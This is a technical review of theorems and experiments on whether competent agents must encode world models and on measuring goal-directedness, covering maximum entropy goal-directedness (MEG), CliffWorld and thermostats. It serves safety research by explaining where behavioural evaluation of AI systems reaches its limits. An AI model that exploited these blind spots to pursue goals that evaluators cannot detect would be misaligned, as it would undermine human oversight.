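*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions do affect the environment, and varies their goals instead of the conditions they face. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities are fixed. The agent sees the current state, takes a goal as an input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice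 between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance, where *δ* is its maximum failure rate.

The agent's choices therefore reveal every transition probability, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Together, these probabilities are a world model because they are enough to simulate the environment.

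To see how the proof works, suppose the maze is slippery, so that moving right from (0,0) reaches (1,0) with probability *p* = 0.7. An investigator who doesn't know *p* gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move right first and then succeed at most *k* times in 10 later attempts at the slippery step, or it can move up first and then succeed more than *k* times in those 10 attempts. The first move commits the agent to one alternative. The agent can always return to (0,0) for another attempt, so only the number of successes is uncertain. It therefore does best by choosing the more likely alternative.

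| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best commitment | Open to an agent with *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than *k* | More than *k* |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than *k* | Either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most *k* | Either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most *k* | At most *k* |

The investigator raises *k* from zero and records the first value, *k*\*, at which the agent opens by moving right. A perfect agent switches at 7, and dividing by the 10 attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent guaranteed only to do half as well as possible might switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. The investigator needs to observe only the agent's opening moves, not the attempts themselves.

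The error bound follows from the same reasoning. Let *X* be the number of successes in *n* attempts. At *k*\* − 1 the agent still chose "more than", so the chance that *X* is at least *k*\* cannot be too small: it is at least (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*). By a standard result, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the chance that *X* exceeds its average by *t* standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + *t*²). Putting these together, *k*\* can be at most 1/√(1 − *δ*) standard deviations above the average *np*, and the choice at *k*\* gives the same limit below it. The standard deviation of *X* is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), so dividing by *n* gives

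|*k*\*/*n* − *p*| ≤ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) )

In the example with *δ* = 0.5, the bound is about 0.2 for 10 attempts and 0.02 for 1,000. A goal with *n* attempts has depth 2*n* + 1, so agents that can handle longer goals must encode more accurate models. This holds even for agents that usually fail, provided their failure rate relative to the best possible stays below a fixed limit under 1. Rare events are an exception in practice. If a transition has a probability of one in a million, an estimate of zero is very close to the truth, so a competent agent may encode nothing about it.

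The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is perfect at reaching goals in the next step, its choices put no limit on what the transition probabilities could be. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever those effects are.

The extraction method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the method still worked fairly well. With agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.032 for depth 100. The experiment shows that the method can work even when agents make mistakes. However, these agents were built to learn a world model and plan with it, so the result is not evidence that an agent built without a world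 model would acquire one.

### Average performance and hidden states

The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at every goal in a set and can observe its whole environment. These assumptions limit how far it applies to real systems, and Wentworth had ruled out any solution that made the second one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops both assumptions and also allows agents that choose partly at random.

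Nayebi's proof treats each choice as a bet on whether something will happen. Let *m* be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let *w* be the chance that the agent takes the worse side. The agent's regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is then

*w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

If the event has probability 0.8 and the agent bets the wrong way a tenth of the time, it wins 74% of its bets when it could have won 80%, a regret of 7.5%. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most events whose probability is not close to 0.5. For the "at most *k*" goals, this again determines where the agent switches, and so the transition probabilities.

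For one choice of a free parameter in the proof, the average error is at most about 2/√*n* plus 1.33 times the average regret, where *n* is the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 3%, this bound is 0.06. Longer goals shrink the first term but not the second, so fixed mediocre performance no longer guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model. However, a tester can estimate average regret from a sample of goals, which isn't enough to establish worst-case regret.

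When part of the environment is hidden, competent behaviour is evidence about the agent's memory. If two corridors look identical at the end, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that has stored the same thing after walking down either corridor must get one of them wrong. Nayebi proved a lower limit on the regret that such confusions cause, so low enough regret rules them out. Simple bets still reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half, since 0.6 and 0.9 call for the same bet. To recover the number, the tester has to offer the agent a choice between the event and lotteries with a range of known odds, and see where its preference changes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also extends the earlier theorem to random choices, hidden states and less general agents.

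Nayebi's memory result comes closest to a claim about internal structure, because it applies to any stored state through which the agent's past affects its choices. But it shows only that this state must distinguish the histories that the tests require the agent to tell apart. A record of everything the agent has seen would do that.

### From theorem to detector

Suppose an investigator runs the slippery-maze procedure on a planner and then on a lookup table that holds the planner's answers. The opening moves are identical, so the procedure recovers the same probability, 0.7, from both. The table neither stores nor computes this number. It is implicit in the point where the answers change from up to right, and the investigator works it out from there. Richens and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for instance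 to plan. Finding out whether a network uses such information requires intervening on its internals.

A system can have a world model without searching. A weather simulation predicts what will happen without choosing anything, and an agent with a perfect map still needs a way to get from the map to a route, which could be a search or a stored rule. None of the theorems from Conant and Ashby to Nayebi shows that a competent system generates candidates and compares them, so the search half of Wentworth's desired conclusion has no proof. The world-model half is proven only in a weak form, because the proofs show that the policy contains information, but not that a separate part holds it.

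To measure regret, a tester also has to know how well the best possible agent would do, which usually requires already knowing how the environment works. This is easy in a random environment with 20 states but very hard when the agent browses the internet. Failing the test would not show that an agent lacks an accurate model, because it could have one and plan badly with it.

The theorems imply that a system that handles many long and varied goals well must contain information about the consequences of actions, so that information is worth looking for. They also undermine the reassuring argument that a system cannot plan because nobody gave it a world model.

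### Do the results cover imitation?

The theorems assume competence, however the system acquired it, so they also cover imitation-trained models that meet their conditions. If a model perfectly copied an expert who was competent at all the goals in Richens and colleagues' proof, it would make the same choices as the expert, and those choices would reveal the same transition probabilities. But accurately copying recorded behaviour is not enough to meet the conditions. The records may contain few long goals or omit what the expert was trying to do, and the expert may have been bad at it.

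Richens and Everitt's theorem comes closest to covering imitation, because it applies to pure prediction, such as guessing the next word of a recorded text, where the guess doesn't change the text. A model that still predicted well after every local change to the process that produced the text would have to encode an approximate causal model of that process. Training only tests prediction on more text of the same kind, which is much easier. Recorded data alone is often not enough to determine what causes what. For example, if two symptoms tend to occur together, a model can learn exactly how often they do without any information about which one causes the other, and then has no basis for predicting how treating one would affect the other.

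A perfect next-word predictor contains a model of text, since it outputs the probability of each possible next word. How much it must also encode about the world described in the text depends on what it has to predict. To predict the moves in a collection of chess games, a model has to keep track of anything about the position that affects what the players do next. Keeping track of the position does not imply that the model compares moves and picks one that wins.

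## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Dennett tests for a goal by asking whether assuming one helps to predict what a system does. Several researchers have turned this test into a calculation that uses only the system's behaviour and surroundings. For example, one could take a chess model trained to imitate people and check how well assuming that it is trying to win predicts its moves. A planner and a lookup table that give the same answers would get the same result, but either could be an implicit optimizer.

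### Agents, devices and changed consequences

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) asked whether a system's behaviour is better explained as that of a device, which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or an agent, which does whatever best serves a goal. They calculated how probable the system's actions would be under each explanation, averaging over many possible rules and several possible goals. They then used Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to find the probability that the system was an agent.

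Tests of the method used a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. The agent explanation assumed that the triangle's goal was one of the balloons. The device explanation assumed that a rule chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its moves about 940 times more probable than the device explanation did. The agent explanation also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. The device explanation fit much better when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall. In the wall-turning case, a simple turning rule predicts the path better than any of the four goals, although one could also describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls.

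The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The device explanation was more probable than an agent with a fixed goal, but less probable than an agent whose goal could change midway. The result also depends on which rules the observer allows for devices. If the observer allows every computable rule, some will simulate agents, which limits the device explanation's disadvantage to a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues accepted this dependence and described their result as a subjective probability.

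Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so the method might count it as an agent. They proposed that a system is an agent if it would choose a different policy when its actions had different consequences. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would not change if someone widened the pipe.

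In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time. An experimenter can put the cheese on the left in 90% of trials, let the mouse learn about the change, and see whether it starts going left. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, experiments like this reveal which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

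This definition is awkward for trained networks, because a network's policy usually stays fixed after training and so will not adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They saw this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. However, an investigator worried about a finished model wants to know which outcomes it will push towards, even if it cannot adapt.

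### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead of a yes-or-no answer. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a clumsy mouse and a skilful one can both want cheese. MEG therefore makes a separate prediction for each attainable level of average utility, using the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. Each prediction assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how successful it is.

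For a single decision, these policies all have the same form. The probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s* is

*p*ᵦ(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β* × *U*(*a*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *U*(*a*′, *s*))

Here *U*(*a*, *s*) is the average utility that follows from the action, and the sum covers every available action *a*′. The number *β* is the rationality parameter. When *β* is zero, the policy chooses at random. As *β* rises, the policy takes the best action more and more reliably, and a negative *β* makes it favour the worst action. The score is then

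MEG = max over *β* of E[ Σ ( ln *p*ᵦ(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

where *n* is the number of available actions, the sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Each bracket compares the log of the probability that the goal hypothesis gave to the chosen action with the log of the probability under random choice.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so the model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^*β*/(e^*β* + e^−*β*). This equals 0.8 when *β* is ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.69, for random choice. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the mouse always goes to the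 cheese, the best *β* is infinite, the predictions are perfect, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Best *β* | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

One can read the score as an amount of evidence. If a mouse goes to the cheese in all ten of its separate trials, the goal hypothesis makes its moves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more probable than random choice does. With eight successes out of ten, the ratio is only about 7. Longer tasks with more actions can yield more evidence and therefore higher scores, so comparing raw scores from different tasks is misleading.

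Fitting *β* to the system also keeps the score from depending on the units of utility. If *β* were always 1, the average log probability for the mouse that never misses would be −0.13 when cheese is worth 1 point and −0.018 when it is worth 2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the scale had changed. With MEG, doubling the utility halves the best *β*, and the score stays the same.

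Often the observer does not know which goal to test. They might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If the mouse can only get the cheese or miss it, there are effectively three possibilities: it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent. They also proved that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week, so the observer does not always need to look far ahead.

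### Scoring a sequence of decisions

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, but an early move can still matter because of what it makes possible later. The calculation therefore works backwards from the last step. At that step, the value *Q* of an action is just the average utility it brings. At each earlier step *t*, it is

*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = E[ *U*ₜ + (1/*β*) ln Σ exp(*β* × *Q*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, *a*′)) ]

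where *s*′ is the next state and the sum covers the actions available there. The second term is a softened maximum. With a large *β*, it is close to the value of the best next action, while a smaller *β* gives more weight to the alternatives. Putting *Q* in place of *U* in the earlier formula gives the predicted policy.

To improve its estimate of *β*, the algorithm then compares the real system's average utility with that of the predicted policy. It raises *β* if the real system does better and lowers it if the real system does worse. This process finds the best value because any local peak in predictive accuracy as *β* varies is also the highest. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts a neural network that represents the utility function. That search can stop at a lower peak, so it yields only a lower bound on the true score.

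The algorithm needs to try out different policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. It doesn't need an explicit causal model of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and warned that the computation might become intractable in more complex environments.

### Why an easy goal gets a lower score

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. Wind carries it one square further up than intended 30% of the time. The agent gains 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square, and loses 1 on any other square.

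MacDermott and colleagues first tested policies that mostly made the best move but sometimes made a random one. When the rate of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the best-fitting utility function the algorithm could find fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both scores were close to zero once 70% of moves were random.

A perfect policy scored 37.8, so 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that makes the best move about nine times in ten. A likely reason is that MEG's model makes serious mistakes rarer than harmless ones. The random moves were chosen regardless of their consequences, so some led towards the cliff, and such moves are plausible only if *β* is low. MEG can therefore give too low a score to a system that pursues a goal but makes an unusual pattern of mistakes.

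They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Every policy in the table is optimal, but the score for the true reward roughly halves as the goal gets bigger. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. In the top row, the algorithm failed to find the best-fitting function, which should predict at least as well as the true reward, and the one it found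 did worse.

### Failures, actions and missing variables

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defended this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's results are to be accidental, and consistent failure is no more accidental than consistent success. They noted that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random choice, as the measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does. The unsigned score has some merit for detecting implicit optimization, because a system that reliably prevents an outcome is also steering the world in a particular direction.

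A more serious problem arises when the utility function can refer to the system's own actions. Any policy without randomness then gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. A language model that only repeated the word "the" would appear to be perfectly pursuing the goal of repeating it. MacDermott and colleagues concluded that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would give little insight.

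A goal can also be trivial because every action satisfies it equally well. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that any variable counts as an agent if its supposed utility function is constant. Such a goal is consistent with any behaviour but doesn't help predict it, and MEG correctly gives it a score of zero. MEG doesn't rule out utility functions that copy the policy, however, so the tester has to exclude actions from the outcomes considered or penalize complicated utility functions. With a language model, the tester could consider the effects of the text, such as whether a reader changes their mind, instead of the text itself.

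The tester then has to choose which outcomes to measure. A system strongly directed towards something the tester didn't think of may get a misleadingly low score. The level of detail also matters, because recording only whether the mouse got the cheese can give a different score from recording where it ended up. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, so a system with a low score may still have a goal.

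The score also depends on the situations in which the system acts. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them into different parts of the environment. MEG cannot separate goals that coincide during testing. In the mazes where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggested combining MEG with the kind of intervention that Kenton and colleagues used, to see which goals still predict behaviour after the environment changes, but left this to future work.

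In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a measure that doesn't require naming a goal. It is the ratio between the probability of getting a policy by choosing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and the probability of getting the same policy by choosing one at random. A variant uses rewards attached to only a few states, which should favour policies that plan further ahead. In random environments with ten states and four actions, simple features of a policy helped a classifier tell which of the two methods had produced it. The policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed tended to stay in the same place less and reach more states.

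Xu and Rivera then examined models' internals instead of their behaviour. They trained copies of the language model Llama 2 7B on maths problems, using either one random token per text or every token as the training signal. A classifier given the models' activations could tell the copies apart, even on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per text in between. They treated training on few tokens as an analogue of pursuing a sparse reward. But a model trained on one token per text also receives much less information, and the classifier may have detected that difference instead of anything to do with goals.

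### Is there an objective fact to measure?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their examples concern goals that a system cannot affect. In a grid without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese does no better than one wandering at random, so no behaviour could reveal which it is doing. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. MEG scores both cases zero, which is right if the score measures evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so it cannot show that the goal is absent.

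Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. An experimenter can test each possibility, for instance by swapping the cheese for another kind, but can always add another condition to the goal. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, the true reward scored 18.9, while the best-fitting utility function scored 35.4 because it matched the narrower set of squares that the agent actually visited. The researchers had computed the policy to be optimal for the wider goal, but an observer would need to know how the policy was produced to favour that goal, because the behaviour alone supports the narrower one.

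MEG is harder to calculate when other agents are involved, because it treats the rest of the world as an environment that responds to one system's decisions. Suppose a mouse competing for cheese sees its rival walk away from the cheese. The rival may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing, and the best response depends on which is true. Each mouse's best policy therefore depends on the other's. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it hard in practice to test AI systems that deal with people, but it doesn't show that there is no goal-directedness to measure.

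Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained separate classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Those classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. However, the experiment examined only the weights of very simple networks, and a network's activations during a task may be easier to interpret.

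Some researchers recommend placing AI systems in realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence, without assuming that the systems have goals. They concede that such simulations may not match how people later use the systems. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, for example, whether a group counts as a single agent can depend on which notion of rationality one adopts.

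MacDermott and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they based MEG on Dennett's view and listed its dependence on the chosen variables among its limitations. MEG has a definite value once the environment, the outcomes and the class of utility functions are fixed, so two careful testers should get the same one. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is strongest against treating that value as a property the system would have regardless of those choices.

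### What behaviour cannot predict

Safety testing is also meant to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that such predictions are limited even under assumptions that favour the observer. They assumed that the agent always picks the action it expects to be best, and that its expectations about the effects of its actions in the original environment are exactly right. They also assumed that the observer knows the agent's utility function and has full data on those effects.

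In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, B works for all and A works for half. The AI is then used with patients who all take another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. One might expect the AI to choose B for them.

However, the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The AI's world model might imply that A works for all of them and B for none. The AI would then expect A to help 80% of patients and B only 40%. A different world model might imply the reverse, so that B would help everyone and A only 20%. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

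Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a choice after someone fixes a variable in this way. Roughly, the new conditions must have been common enough in the old data. If 90% of patients in the old data had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, B would help at least 90% and A at most 55%, whatever the AI believed about the other 10% of patients, so the AI would certainly choose B.

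If an AI agent knows that something about the environment has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any choice it might make, however much of its earlier behaviour they have seen. Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's earlier proof that an agent's decisions can reveal its causal model, because that proof uses decisions made after a very large number of changes. An observer can also predict more by making assumptions about how the variables affect one another, though these may be wrong.

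Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the AI has learned its own notion of health, which agrees with a healthy test result at least 90% of the time. In the original example, B could then be worse than A in the AI's estimate by up to 64 percentage points, compared with 40 before. If nothing connects the AI's notion of health to the measured one, the old data put no limit on the difference. An observer looking for implicit optimization usually starts without any such connection, because nobody gave the system a goal.

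Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour may not be enough to determine some of its beliefs. For example, Bellot and colleagues proved that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its decisions fair, meaning that it expects a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group.

### Adding internal evidence

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite these problems as reasons to combine behavioural tests with measurements of a model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through grids described in text. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls, which could reflect limited ability rather than a weaker goal. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and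 goal positions, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model's behaviour did not depend on the particular layouts.

The model's mistakes, however, showed a consistent pull towards keys, even useless ones. In one test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the exit, with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key 67% of the time. A tester who scored the model only on reaching the exit would treat this pattern as noise.

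Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that extract particular information from a network's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal, since a move that is wrong on the real grid may make sense given the model's inaccurate map.

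## Do fixed rules and heuristic search count as goal-directed?

A thermostat checks a room once an hour, turning the heater on if the room is cold and leaving it off if the room is warm. Both readings are equally likely. Each action brings the room into the desired temperature band or keeps it there, while the opposite action would leave the room outside it. If the supposed goal is to stay in the band, the thermostat picks the better of two actions every time. Its MEG, which measures how much better its actions can be predicted from the goal than by assuming random choice, is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is the highest possible score for a single choice between two actions, and the same score as the mouse that never misses the cheese. The thermostat reaches it without comparing options or predicting anything.

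### What the thermostat's score measures

MEG adds up over separate decisions, so the thermostat's score reaches 38.1 nats after 55 readings. This is slightly more than the 37.8 nats of the perfect CliffWorld policy, which had to steer past a cliff in wind.

A thermostat with two readings and two actions can follow only four fixed rules for choosing an action from the current reading. If the room warms whenever the heater is on and cools whenever it is off, each rule is the perfect policy for some simple goal.

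| Rule | Goal it serves perfectly | MEG for staying in the band | MEG for warming the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | Stay in the band | 0.69 | 0 |
| Heat when warm | Stay out of the band | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always heat | Warm the room | 0 | 0.69 |
| Never heat | Cool the room | 0 | 0.69 |

An observer who tried all four goals and kept the highest score would give 0.69 to every possible thermostat, including one with a jammed switch. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the same point about a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°, which one can describe as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. A match between a system and a goal is more informative when the system is larger. The small maze has 262,144 possible rules that assign one of four moves to each of its nine squares, but only nine goals of the form "reach this square", so few of the rules serve any of these goals.

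The definition of goal-directedness used here also requires the goal to predict behaviour better than a simpler description does. The thermostat fails this condition because "heat when cold" predicts its actions perfectly. MEG does not test the condition, so a tester would have to add a comparison with simple rules, such as the one Orseau and colleagues used. The thermostat still keeps the room within its temperature band, so a system can reliably push the world towards a particular state without being goal-directed in this sense.

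The score also depends on the room. If the heater is too weak to change the temperature, MEG is zero, even though the thermostat switches on and off exactly as before. MEG was also zero for the mouse in a grid without cheese.

Reversing the wiring, so that the thermostat's "on" signal turns the heater off and its "off" signal turns the heater on, can distinguish the rule from a learner. The thermostat would keep sending the same signals, so a cold room would stay cold and a warm one would overheat. It would not meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have different consequences. MEG would stay at 0.69, because the room would now miss the band every time and the unsigned score is as high for reliable failure as for reliable success.

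### Tests that thermostats fail

Some proposed criteria for agency exclude thermostats. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes. Class I systems respond to the current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but process information in a fixed way. Class III systems process information in a way that changes as a result of their own activity. Kagan and colleagues treat membership of Class III as necessary but not sufficient for agency.

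Kagan and colleagues put the thermostat in Class I, even if it adjusts its own threshold. But they also list "bang-bang" thermostats, which likewise switch fully on or off, as an example of Class II. The classification therefore seems to depend partly on how one describes the device, which is awkward because they object to theories that make agency depend on the observer's perspective. Their criterion separates systems that adapt from systems that do not, so it would also appear to exclude the breadth-first search program, which searches every maze by following the same instructions.

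In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts propose five measures of intention that use only observable behaviour. One of them, conflict, is how uncertain an observer remains about a system's action after seeing what is happening around it. Another, cognitive control, is higher when a system acts despite cues that made the action less likely, as when a commuter walks past a $20 bill. The thermostat scores zero on both because the temperature reading completely determines its action and it faces no distractions.

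The tight link between the thermostat's reading and its action, which gives it a perfect MEG, therefore counts against it here. Uncertainty alone isn't a sign of intention, since someone who chooses by throwing a die has plenty of it. Pandžić and colleagues accept that none of their five features is enough by itself. But the breadth-first program also has no conflict by this measure, because the map and the marker's position determine its next move, so a loose link between stimulus and response is a poor test for search in a deterministic program.

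### Preferences and beliefs in simple machines

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state by a fixed rule based on its neighbours' states. Nothing in the grid is labelled as an agent, but Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016 that one could use Bayes' theorem to assign preferences to patterns in it. One starts with a prior probability for each utility function, which is higher for simpler functions, and multiplies it by the probability of seeing the pattern if it were pursuing that utility. The method was meant to support ethical theories based on satisfying everyone's preferences, which need a way to determine who has which preferences.

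MacDermott and colleagues note that Oesterheld did not specify a model of how something pursuing a given utility would behave. Without one, nobody can calculate the second probability. MEG supplies such a model, but the observer still has to decide which cells form the system and which form its environment.

Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, shows why watching a pattern's undisturbed behavior isn't enough to tell whether it is goal-directed. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. As long as nothing gets in its way, it moves as it would if it were trying to reach the corner of the grid. But deleting one of its five cells is enough to destroy it. Because it doesn't recover from disturbances, it is a very poor optimizing system by Flint's definition.

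Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor took another approach in 2021, asking when one can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs. Suppose a coin has an 80% chance of landing on one side, but nobody knows which. A machine adds 1 to a counter for each head and subtracts 1 for each tail. Each head quadruples the odds that the coin favours heads, so one can read a count of 1 as an 80% belief that it does, a count of 2 as 94% and a count of 3 as 98%. Every change in the count then updates the belief as Bayes' rule requires. If the counter could not go above 2, this reading would fail, because a third head in a row should raise the belief but would leave the machine in the same state.

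In 2022, Biehl and Virgo added goals by counting a machine as an agent, relative to an interpretation, if its states behave like beliefs about a hidden situation and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The thermostat easily qualifies because its "on" state can stand for certainty that the room is cold, and heating is then the best way to reach the band. This kind of interpretation limits which beliefs we can assign to a machine, but it doesn't require the machine to search or keep a separate record of its beliefs.

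### Sorting algorithms that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in three standard methods of sorting numbers. Normally one program moves all the numbers, but in their version each of 100 numbers is a "cell" that follows its own rule. A bubble-sort cell swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. An insertion-sort cell moves left past larger neighbours once everything to its left is sorted. A selection-sort cell tries to take the leftmost position, but shifts its target one place right whenever a smaller number is already there.

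The arrays sorted themselves, and they handled frozen cells, which could not move on their own, better than the traditional versions did. With three frozen cells that others could still push aside, self-sorting bubble sort left an average of 2.6 cells out of order and selection sort left 13.2. When nothing could move the frozen cells, bubble sort left 5.4 and selection sort left 2.9.

The arrays also sometimes became less sorted before they improved. Zhang and colleagues called this delayed gratification and compared it to an animal going around an obstacle. In self-sorting bubble sort, their index of this behavior rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They took this as evidence that the backtracking was a response to the frozen cells. The traditional versions showed delayed gratification too.

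This result depends on how one measures progress. The score was the percentage of cells larger than the cell to their left, with the first cell always counted as correct. The array 2, 4, 1, 3 scores 75%. Bubble sort can swap the 4 and the 1 to give 2, 1, 4, 3, which scores only 50%, and two more swaps then bring the score to 100%. Another measure is the number of pairs that are in the wrong order, which is three in the first array and two in the second. Every swap of neighbours in bubble or insertion sort removes exactly one such pair, with or without frozen cells. Neither method ever loses progress by this second measure, so the apparent detour needs no special explanation.

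Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different rules. The cells had no information about which rule other cells followed, but cells with the same rule clustered together during sorting. The clustering score, which is the share of cells next to one of the same type, started at 0.5. In a control, the two types had different labels but identical rules.

| Mixture | Peak clustering in the control | Peak clustering with different rules | When it peaked |
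|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 42% of the way through |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
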